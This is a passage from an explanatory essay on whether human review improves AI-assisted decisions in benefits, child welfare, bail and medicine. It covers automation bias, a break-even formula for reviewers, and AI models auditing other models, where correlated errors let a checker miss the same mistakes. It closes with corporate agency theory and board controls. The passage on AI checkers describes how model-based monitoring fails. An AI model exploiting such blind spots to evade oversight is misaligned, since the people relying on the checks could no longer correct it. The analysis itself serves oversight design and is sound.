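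These professionals mostly erred by ignoring the AI, but automation bias, the tendency to trust it too much, can be just as serious among experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans, along with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

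Anchoring is people's tendency to stay too close to a number they have just seen, even a meaningless one. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack asked German legal professionals to roll loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a three gave her about five months on average, while those who rolled a nine gave her about eight. A risk score at the top of a claimant's file might have a similar effect, although the score, unlike the dice roll, contains some information.

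*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes research on judges in Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated the sentence that official guidelines recommended. Judges were more likely to accept the error when it shortened a violent offender's sentence, and tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high.

Reviewers may also accept advice when it matches their prejudices and reject it when it doesn't, which researchers call selective adherence. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports tests of this in the Netherlands. In a study of 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that fitted group stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants surveyed shortly after the childcare benefits scandal.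 The researchers suspected that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

Selective adherence can affect real decisions too. Kentucky introduced a risk tool to increase releases on bail. Judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, according to research described in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). Releases didn't rise overall, and the racial gap widened.

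Finally, people may get worse at a task when a machine usually helps them with it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found growths in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. This was an observational study, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the drop.

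If the same happens in a benefits office, officials who rarely work out a claim themselves will gradually get worse at spotting the software's mistakes. Green adds that checking was never easier than deciding, because agencies often adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions.

### Screening calls about children

The exception Green mentions is a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers take phone reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that the child will be reported again or removed from home. It labels cases with a high enough risk of removal as "mandatory" investigations, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate one.

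A software fault then caused some of the tool's inputs to come through wrongly, often as zeros, so workers saw some scores that were too high or too low. Researchers could not ethically have introduced these errors as a test. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done in 11,802 referrals.

The workers investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified. When investigators visited families in this range, they accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

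This is good evidence that workers can resist a faulty score, but they resisted some faults much better than others. They showed little sign of recognising scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. They also investigated more than half of the families that the tool had wrongly labelled as mandatory, a needless harm to those parents that a reviewer should have prevented.

The workers didn't have to know the software was broken, because they had the phone call and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who start work with a score already on the screen would do as well. Most of the scoring errors were also small, and the recalculated score was only a prediction, so disagreeing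 with it wasn't necessarily a mistake.

The workers' discretion also reduced racial disparities. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. In the cases where workers had a choice, the tool would have sent investigators to 67.9% of the Black children and 50.0% of the white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool sent investigators to 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

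However, the gap was already 7.8 points before the county introduced the tool. The workers seem mainly to have stopped the tool from widening it. The comparison also slightly favours the workers, because relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of many more children of both races. A fairer test would have limited the tool to the number of investigations the county carried out.

The same analysis also shows why claims about accuracy need care. In their original paper, the researchers found that the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it. The county then sent them corrected data, and the workers came out two points ahead. The researchers now think the data can't settle which is more accurate. They also point out that the workers aren't trying to predict the same thing as the tool. A worker who sends help because a child is hungry tonight may be right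 even if nobody removes the child from home.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a randomised trial of a similar tool in another American county. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For some of the 4,681 cases, chosen at random, they could also look at the tool's score, which they were free to ignore.

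Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about as many families overall. The teams did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that they spent less effort on a family's history and more on whether its circumstances had changed. The improvement was concentrated in complex cases, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty.

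The trial compared social workers who had an algorithm with social workers who didn't. It shows that the algorithm helped them, but is weaker evidence that they improved on the algorithm's decisions. Grimon and Mills could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone, so they estimated how it would have performed and concluded that people using it probably did better than it would have alone. They also found signs of smaller racial and income gaps in harm to children, but the reductions were not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black.

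### Bail decisions

American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many courts, a tool advises them by estimating the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied what happened when judges overrode such advice in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They used records from one American city, starting in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

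A defendant in jail cannot skip a court date, so nobody can see directly whether the judge was right to keep him there. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* develops statistical methods to estimate what would have happened if jailed defendants had been released. It finds that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of them made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, according to the abstract. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, give the number of judges as 62, so only about six beat the algorithm.

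These judges had full authority to disagree, and most of them used it badly when measured by whether they predicted misconduct. But a judge may have other reasons for an override. If she releases a mother whose children would otherwise go into care, and the mother misses a hearing, the judge may still think the release was right.

Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of giving a judge a risk score, and their results were more favourable to human judgment. The score came from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that adds up points for nine factors. Preliminary data in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) suggested that the tool's recommendations were harsher than necessary. A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024), found that the recommendations did not make the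 judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the tool, or with a language model of the time, would have made the decisions less accurate.

The trial involved a single judge, who may have been unusually good, and today's language models are much stronger than the one in that analysis. Still, the trial is a reason not to assume that any algorithm beats any judge. Judges in Virginia also did some good by departing from a sentencing tool. According to *Ghosting the Machine*, the tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, although their departures also reduced some of its benefits.

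Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's framework helps to explain these mixed results. The software predicts from recorded facts, *X*, such as age and past convictions. A judge knows *X* too, but unrecorded facts, *U*, and noise, *ε*, also affect her prediction. *U* might be a sign of real remorse, and *ε* might be the judge's tiredness. An override improves the prediction when the judge gains more accuracy from *U* than she loses from *ε*.

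The tools are only moderately accurate. Suppose we pick one defendant who will get into trouble and one who won't. A perfect tool would always give the first a higher risk score, and a useless one would do so half the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found rates between 64% and 73%. So the judges have many errors to correct, but usually little evidence about which cases the tools got wrong.

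In many welfare cases, *U* is something an official can check, such as a payslip that the software missed. Predicting whether a claimant will commit fraud next year is more like a bail decision.

### When clerks almost never disagree

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups based on 24 pieces of information. The group determined what help a person could apply for, and people in the third group were often offered very little. Clerks could change the result, but they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

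The clerks didn't necessarily trust the program. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work. But clerks mostly lacked time to consider the result in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this kind of problem mathematically. In their model, a recommendation also acts as a default, and departing from it has a downside for the decision-maker, so a clerk may accept advice she believes is wrong.

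Advice can protect officials from blame as well as threaten them. In a natural experiment, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, possibly because judges who follow a recommendation get less of the blame if the defendant commits a crime.

In *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish program in the *Journal of European Social Policy*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that earlier research focused too much on reviewers' mental limitations. Using several research methods, she found that policy, the organisation, professional factors and the technology itself all shaped how staff supervised the program. This fits the clerks' behaviour better than automation bias alone, since training them to think more critically would have done little about their supervisors' influence.

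But the 1% figure may understate the clerks' influence. Clerks interviewed each person and chose the closest match from a list of set answers, including 22 possible obstacles to finding work, so a sympathetic clerk could have affected the result before the program calculated it. AlgorithmWatch also reports that practice varied widely between offices. The computer's result was effectively final in many areas and only part of a broader assessment in others. Poland decided to abolish the system after its Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the system used.

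### Explanations, first judgments, training and feedback

In the studies that Green reviewed, all from before 2022, explaining an AI's predictions did not improve how people used them, and sometimes led people to trust wrong predictions more.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians. They deliberately biased some of the AI models, for example by making one lean towards pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Advice from the biased models reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the AI, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, even though those parts were often irrelevant to the diagnosis.

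Language models may make the problem worse because they can write much more persuasive explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues gave 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, both right and wrong. But people relied less on the wrong answers when the model also gave its sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. A link to the payslip might therefore help a benefits official more than a fluent paragraph about why the claimant seems ineligible.

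Another remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for a meal. The methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants disliked the most effective ones.

Judging first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

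The method also uses much of the time the AI was meant to save. If Nevada's referees had to reach their own decisions before opening the appeals tool's drafts, they could not rule in five minutes. An office could find the time to do this for a sample of cases, or for those where an error would do the most damage.

Training helps somewhat, but Green cites evidence that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more recent trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six imaginary patients with a language model's advice. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73% on average, compared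 with 85% for the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented an even larger drop.

The Italian and German professionals asked for feedback, and reviewers seem to need it to learn which of their overrides were mistakes. But feedback can backfire if they hear only about the AI's errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even when the evidence clearly showed it was more accurate than they were. Useful feedback would have to show reviewers their own errors as well.

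Appeals alone won't provide that kind of feedback, since they reveal so few wrongful grants. A benefits office would also have to re-examine a random sample of finished cases, including those where the official and the AI had agreed.

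## Does human review still help when the AI is more accurate?

A benefits office can re-examine a random sample of finished cases to estimate how often the AI was wrong, how many of its errors the reviewers corrected, and how many of its correct decisions they wrongly changed. It can then tell whether its reviewers reduce errors or add to them. The answer can change even if the reviewers work exactly as before, because a more accurate AI leaves them fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions that they could wrongly change.

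### The break-even point

Call the AI's error rate *p*, the share of its errors that reviewers correct *r*, and the share of its correct decisions that they spoil *f*. If mistakes of every kind matter equally, review helps only when the errors corrected, *p* × *r*, outnumber the errors added, (1 − *p*) × *f*. This rearranges to:

*p* > *f* / (*r* + *f*)

Suppose reviewers correct half of the AI's errors but make 4% of its correct decisions wrong. Review then reduces the total number of errors only if the AI's error rate is above the break-even point of 0.04 / 0.54, or about 7.4%. The figures below show how the same reviewers would affect 1,000 decisions by a good AI and by a poor one.

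| | AI wrong in 5% of cases | AI wrong in 20% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors before review | 50 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewers correct | 25 | 100 |
| New errors they make | 38 | 32 |
| Errors after review | 63 | 132 |

The break-even point depends on the ratio of *r* to *f*. If a manager tells reviewers to override less often and they halve their overrides of right and wrong decisions alike, *r* and *f* both halve and the break-even point stays at 7.4%. When the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, reviewers have to be more than 99 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one to reduce errors overall. Few people can do that by reading the same file as the AI and forming a different opinion. But a reviewer who reverses a refusal only after finding the missing payslip will rarely reverse a correct decision. If she corrects 60% of errors and reverses 0.5% of correct decisions,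 her break-even point is about 0.8%.

For yes-or-no decisions, human review reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are right. The office could check this by having a second official re-examine a sample of overrides.

Overseers need to do more than spot the AI's errors. Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding standard called synergy, in which the person and the AI together outperform either alone. To reach it, overseers must correct the AI's mistakes and also trust it when it is working well.

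### When one mistake is worse than the other

The break-even error rate changes when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Suppose officials review only refusals. Each error they correct spares someone a wrongful refusal, and each correct refusal they overturn becomes a wrongful grant. If a wrongful refusal does *k* times as much harm as a wrongful grant, the break-even rate becomes *f* / (*k* × *r* + *f*). With the same reviewers and *k* at 5, it falls from 7.4% to 1.6%.

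If 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, the reviewers correct 25 of them but also make 38 wrongful grants. Errors rise from 50 to 63, but if a wrongful refusal counts as five units of harm and a wrongful grant as one, total harm falls from 250 units to 163. If these officials reviewed approvals instead, each correct decision they overturned would become a wrongful refusal, and the share of AI decisions that must be wrong for review to reduce harm would rise to about 29%.

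This is a good argument for rules like WISeR's, which require a clinician to review refusals but not approvals. It is weaker for donor kidneys, because giving a kidney to the wrong patient also means wrongly refusing another. Someone also has to choose *k*, and reviewers' time costs money that an agency could spend elsewhere.

### People, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI, and the two together performed. In over 95% of the combined systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as in case review.

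On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever was better alone. The difference was small, at 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Where people were better alone, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. But where the AI was better alone, adding a person made results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's.

The combination also did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, so an office that will keep its officials deciding every claim has good reason to give them an AI. The less encouraging comparison applies to an office that already uses software to decide claims and is considering adding reviewers.

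Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments in which people used an AI that was right 73% of the time, either to spot fake hotel reviews or to classify pictures of birds. With the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have been more accurate without them. With the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the combination was more accurate than either alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

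The results varied widely, and the participants ranged from doctors to online workers. An agency also can't choose the better of human and AI until it has tested both, which many agencies haven't done. Telling people how confident the AI was made no significant difference. Combining people and AI looked more promising for creating things such as text or images, though that gain could have been due to chance. Deciding an appeal isn't that kind of task, though writing up the ruling may be.

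Most of the newer comparisons come from medicine. In a 2024 trial of 50 doctors, those who could use a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those who couldn't scored 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial on treatment decisions, doctors scored higher with GPT-4 but took longer. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that doctors using GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

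Doctors have since benefited more from AI. *From Tool to Teammate* tested 70 clinicians with a program that compared their diagnosis with its own and commented on the disagreements. The clinicians did much better than colleagues with the usual resources, whether they or the AI gave a diagnosis first. The AI alone scored higher than the clinicians using it, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

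Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, report enough detail to calculate a break-even. They asked 46 doctors 16 dermatology questions each, first unaided and then with an AI's answer and its sources. The AI got 92 of the 736 answers wrong, so *p* was 12.5%. The doctors' final answers were right in 31 of those 92 cases, so *r* was about 34%, and wrong in 67 of the 644 cases that the AI got right, so *f* was about 10%. This puts the break-even at about 24%, nearly twice the AI's error rate. The doctors made 215 errors unaided and 128 with the AI's help, while the AI alone made 92.

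| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Pictures of birds (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Diagnosis (*From Tool to Teammate*) | 75% | 90% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if the clinician did |

In 61 of the 67 spoiled answers, the doctor started with a wrong answer and did not accept the AI's right one. Deference also caused errors. When the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the AI's sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an office can't rely on links to the evidence to keep its reviewers alert. A link to a payslip, for example, helps only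 if the official checks that the payslip is for the right month.

The AI's 12.5% error rate may also understate how often it is wrong, because the questions came from public exam collections that could have been in its training data. On free-text questions based on newer case reports, the same system got about 38% wrong. The two formats aren't directly comparable, but at that error rate the same doctors might well have improved on the AI.

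The 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with harder and more realistic cases. In it, 101 American doctors wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Doctors with AI wrote better plans than doctors without it but still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used the assistant exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average and left out many of its good suggestions. If they had added all the suggestions it gave them, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and those suggestions alone.

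So the doctors did know things the AI had missed. The scoring may also have favoured the AI, because it rewarded thoroughness and ignored cost. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites research in which clinicians beat a conversational AI on the practicality and cost-effectiveness of their plans, both of which would matter to an agency with a fixed budget.

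People and AI can be more accurate when their judgments are pooled and no one person or system makes the final decision. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers combined more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI systems had made of over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only AIs, because the two tend to make different mistakes. This is good evidence that human judgment still adds information. But pooling several independent opinions is quite different from giving one hurried official a finished decision and the power to veto it, and most benefits offices could not afford to pool opinions on every claim.

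There is much less evidence from benefits offices. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to American food aid, mentions a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when it was accurate. The doctors in the medical trials worked from written cases and couldn't examine the patient or order another test, so those trials may understate what a benefits official who can phone an employer would add.

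### Three responses

Suppose an agency discovers that human review raises the number of errors from 50 to 63 in every 1,000 decisions. It could keep its reviewers anyway because claimants are owed a hearing and someone to answer for the decision. This position is coherent, but the agency should acknowledge the 13 extra mistakes. They are hardest to defend when reviewers turn correct awards into refusals, because claimants then lose money to a safeguard meant to benefit them. The agency could avoid some of these mistakes, since an official can listen to one claimant and explain the decision without checking everybody else's file.

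Another response is to stop reviewing cases where review does harm. Wu and colleagues argue that as the volume of AI advice grows, continuous case-by-case oversight doesn't scale, and doctors can't sustain it mentally. They add that the remaining errors of a more accurate AI can be more dangerous, because people trust it and stop checking.

An agency that follows this advice should not rely on the AI's average error rate. Suppose the 50 errors consist of 16 among 800 simple claims and 34 among 200 claims from people with irregular earnings. The same reviewers would add about 23 errors to the simple claims and remove about 10 from the irregular-earnings claims. If the agency dropped all review, it would lose that reduction in errors on the irregular-earnings claims.

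Cases that are hard for the AI may be hard for people too. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a model that gave good advice overall but did worse on complex cases. Without its advice, doctors chose the best treatment in only 47% of complex cases. An agency should measure how accurately its staff decide difficult claims before assuming that they will do better than the AI.

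A third option is to have people set the rules and hear appeals while software handles routine claims. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) makes a strong case for this in what it calls high-volume, low-discretion decisions. When one of thousands of officials has an unusual bias, reversing one of her decisions on appeal does little to change the rest, but a court order to fix an agency's algorithm benefits every later claimant. Caputo would have people and democratic institutions resolve conflicts of values, such as how to balance drug safety against patients' access to treatment.

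Caputo's argument is weakest in its account of which decisions are routine. Caputo counts disability claims as low-discretion because officials match medical facts to a legal definition, but deciding whether someone's pain prevents her from working can take a lot of judgment. Appeals also can help only the people who file them. A claimant who gives up after a wrongful refusal isn't helped by a well-written rule or an excellent judge, so an agency that moves its staff out of case review still needs some way to find her.

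### AI that helps people oversee

Caputo suggests that other AI systems could find wrongful refusals that nobody contests. People can't review the millions of decisions that agencies make each year, but an AI auditor could in theory check them all, compare similar claims, watch for changes over time and send troubling decisions to a person. He points out that the alternative is often no review at all. This is the best argument for AI-assisted oversight, and it applies particularly well to uncontested refusals.

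Under Caputo's "deference to audit", an agency would document, test and monitor its AI and have someone independent verify the work. Judges would then presume that the technical side of the agency's decisions was reasonable, though a claimant could still win by proving a specific flaw. The plan depends on the cost of auditing rising more slowly than the complexity of the systems. Caputo accepts that it fails otherwise, and that AI overseers may introduce errors and biases of their own.

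The break-even formula applies to AI checkers as much as to people. In experiments reported in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), language models checked work against compliance rules. When they also saw an elaborate record of the procedure behind the work, they didn't miss more errors, but some of them confidently rejected correct work more often, which raised *f*. An agency could limit the damage by letting the checker refer a case to an official but not change the decision itself.

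A harder problem is that the checker may make the same mistakes as the AI it checks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how often two models will both accept a false statement:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. Suppose the deciding model accepts 5% of false statements such as "this claimant sent no payslips", and the checker accepts 10%. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 0.5%. If the checker shared all of the deciding model's errors, both would accept 5%, and the checker would catch none of those errors.

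Real models fall in between. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between their written answers. At that correlation, the two models in the example would both accept about 2.1% of the false statements. The checker would expose about 57% of the deciding model's errors, compared with 90% if the two models' errors were independent. The models in the study judged the same fixed statements, and the researchers warn that errors may overlap more when one model judges another's work.

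Buying the checker from a different company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues also used probes, which estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of each model mattered more than its family. Wu and colleagues are a little more optimistic. In their medical cases, models scored 2.6 points higher when they reviewed another company's model than when they reviewed themselves, though the quality of the final reviewer again mattered more.

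As AI models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to detect the ones that remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, as do models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable.

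Some shared errors are easy to find. An agency can ask both models whether a claimant's income is above the limit, and then separately whether it is at or below the limit. If both models answer yes to both questions, the agency knows they have made a mistake, even without knowing the claimant's income. But models that are consistently wrong will pass this test. To catch those errors, an official has to check the original payslips for a random sample of the cases on which the models agree. She should work without an AI-written summary, for much the same reason that Colorado bars AI assistance in the reviews claimants request.

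## How are executives audited and controlled, and does it work?

People had to supervise decision-makers who knew more than they did long before AI. Shareholders own a large company but leave its managers to run it, and few could tell whether a new factory was a sound investment or the chief executive's vanity project. In 1776 Adam Smith doubted that company directors, as "managers rather of other people's money than of their own", would watch over it as carefully as business partners watch over theirs.

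### Other people's money

Jensen and Meckling (1976) turned Smith's worry into a theory in *Theory of the Firm*. In an agency relationship, one person, the principal, engages another, the agent, to make decisions on the principal's behalf. If both pursue their own interests, the agent will sometimes put her own ahead of the principal's. For example, shareholders may want profit, while the chief executive wants a bigger company, a private jet or a quiet life.

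The agent usually also knows more than the principal. Marks (1999), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control*, describes the resulting costs as adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection means that owners may hire the wrong manager because they can't judge the candidates' ability. Moral hazard means that a manager may work less or spend more because the owners can't see what she does.

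Jensen and Meckling identify three agency costs. The principal spends money on monitoring, which includes budgets, pay schemes and operating rules as well as inspections. The agent may spend money on bonding, which means reassuring the principal, for instance by hiring an independent auditor to vouch for her accounts. The residual loss is whatever the principal still loses through the agent's decisions.

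It is usually worth accepting some losses that an audit could prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager wastes $100,000 a year if nobody checks. An audit costing $20,000 would cut the waste to $30,000, and a far more intrusive one costing $90,000 would end it. The cheaper audit is the better choice because it brings the total cost down to $50,000. So a company where some misconduct continues may still have sensible controls. But this calculation works only if whoever chooses the audit also bears the losses. When owners economise on safety checks, the losses may fall on their customers.

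### Four steps in a decision

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps. For example, a manager proposes a new factory (initiation), the board approves it (ratification), the manager has it built (implementation), and someone measures how well she did and rewards her accordingly (monitoring). They call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control".

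Their main claim is that an organisation should separate management from control when its decision-makers don't bear most of the financial consequences. A manager who could approve her own factory might choose one that was good for her career and bad for the shareholders. But she may know more about the business than anyone else, so it would be wasteful to have someone else design the project. If she designs it and someone else approves it, the company can use her knowledge without giving her the final decision.

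A baker who owns her shop doesn't need anyone else to approve a new oven, because she loses her own money if it's a mistake. In law and accounting partnerships, small teams also make most decisions about their own cases, but the partners share the profits and the liability, so they have good reason to watch one another.

A large company's board of directors can hire, fire and pay the senior managers. Fama and Jensen expect some of those managers to sit on the board because they know the business. Outside directors settle disputes among the managers, set their pay and look for replacements. Most outside directors are executives or other decision-makers elsewhere, and Fama and Jensen think they will do the job properly to protect their reputations.

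This seems optimistic. Fama and Jensen expect managers to nominate the outside directors even when the system is working well, and a director who owes her seat to the chief executive has a reason to be agreeable. They also rely partly on outsiders being able to buy up the shares of a badly run company and replace its managers. Their evidence is indirect. They argue that organisations with separated functions have survived competition, which suggests that the separation is useful but doesn't measure how much misconduct it prevents. And they discuss only private organisations, whereas a government office can survive for decades with poor controls.

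### One contract and many controls

Suppose the chief executive of a publicly traded American bakery chain wants to buy $3 million of flour a year from her brother's mill at well above the market price. Several controls might stop her.

An executive may have a spending limit, such as $1 million, and need someone else's approval for a larger contract. She could get round the limit by splitting a $3 million contract into four of $750,000 each, so a well-written rule adds together all dealings with the same supplier.

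The company may require the finance director to co-sign every payment to the mill. A fraud then needs two dishonest people, or one dishonest person and one careless one. The second signature offers little protection if the finance director signs 200 payments every Friday afternoon, or if the chief executive decides his bonus.

Separating duties applies the same idea to routine work. One employee orders the flour, another records what reaches the warehouse, and a third pays the invoice. If the mill bills for 100 tonnes and delivers 80, the employee who placed the order can't hide the shortfall without help from the one who recorded the delivery. Fama and Jensen mention a standard rule from auditing textbooks that whoever bills customers should not also receive or record their payments, because that person could pocket a payment and adjust the records to match.

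Internal auditors are employees who test whether these controls work. They might compare the mill's prices with those of its competitors, or notice that its owner shares a surname with an executive. If their report goes only to the chief executive, she can suppress it. Companies therefore usually have internal auditors report directly to the board's audit committee, which generally consists of outside directors.

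An external auditor is an independent accounting firm that gives an opinion on whether the company's accounts are fair. It would check that the $3 million went where the company recorded, and it should make sure that the company disclosed the family connection. It would not normally judge whether the flour was good value. Another weakness is that the company pays the auditor, so an auditor who causes trouble may lose the client.

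A board can refuse a contract, demand rival bids or tell the chief executive to leave the room while it decides. But it can do these things only if it hears about the contract, and a board that meets six times a year can't examine every purchase.

Congress added more controls in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after Enron and WorldCom collapsed in accounting scandals. The chief executive and finance chief of a public company must personally certify its financial reports, and knowingly making a false certification is a crime. The bakery's chief executive would find it hard to claim later that she had never looked at the accounts. Section 404 covers internal controls, the procedures that keep the accounts accurate, such as separated duties. As The Accountant explains, section 404(a) requires managers to assess how effective these controls are, and section 404(b) requires an outside auditor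 to attest to their assessment.

Other controls work after the event. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf to recover its losses from the chief executive. The company may also be able to claw back her bonus. Under rules the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2022, listed companies must recover bonuses based on misstated accounts, even if the executive did nothing wrong. The rules wouldn't help if the bakery had recorded its overpriced flour accurately. The board can also dismiss her, which is quicker than suing and doesn't require proof of a crime. Dismissal may not deter someone who is about to retire or whose contract promises her a large payment when she leaves.

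### What a board has to find out

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts decide much of what directors owe to shareholders. In 1963 the state's Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to operate "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's 1996 decision in *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* expanded boards' duty to oversee their companies. Caremark, a health care company, had pleaded guilty to mail fraud after an investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for letting this happen. The court found little evidence against the directors and approved a modest settlement. It also reasoned that boards need to approve only the most important acts, such as mergers and the appointment of the chief executive, but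 that employees much lower down can do the company enormous damage. Directors must therefore try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that brings timely and accurate information to senior managers and the board.

This duty is easy to satisfy. Directors are liable only if they completely failed to create a reporting system, or created one and then consciously failed to monitor it. When the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in 2006, it ruled in favour of a bank's directors even though the bank had paid $50 million because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions as federal law required. The directors had set up a compliance program, and no warnings had reached them. The Court of Chancery called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

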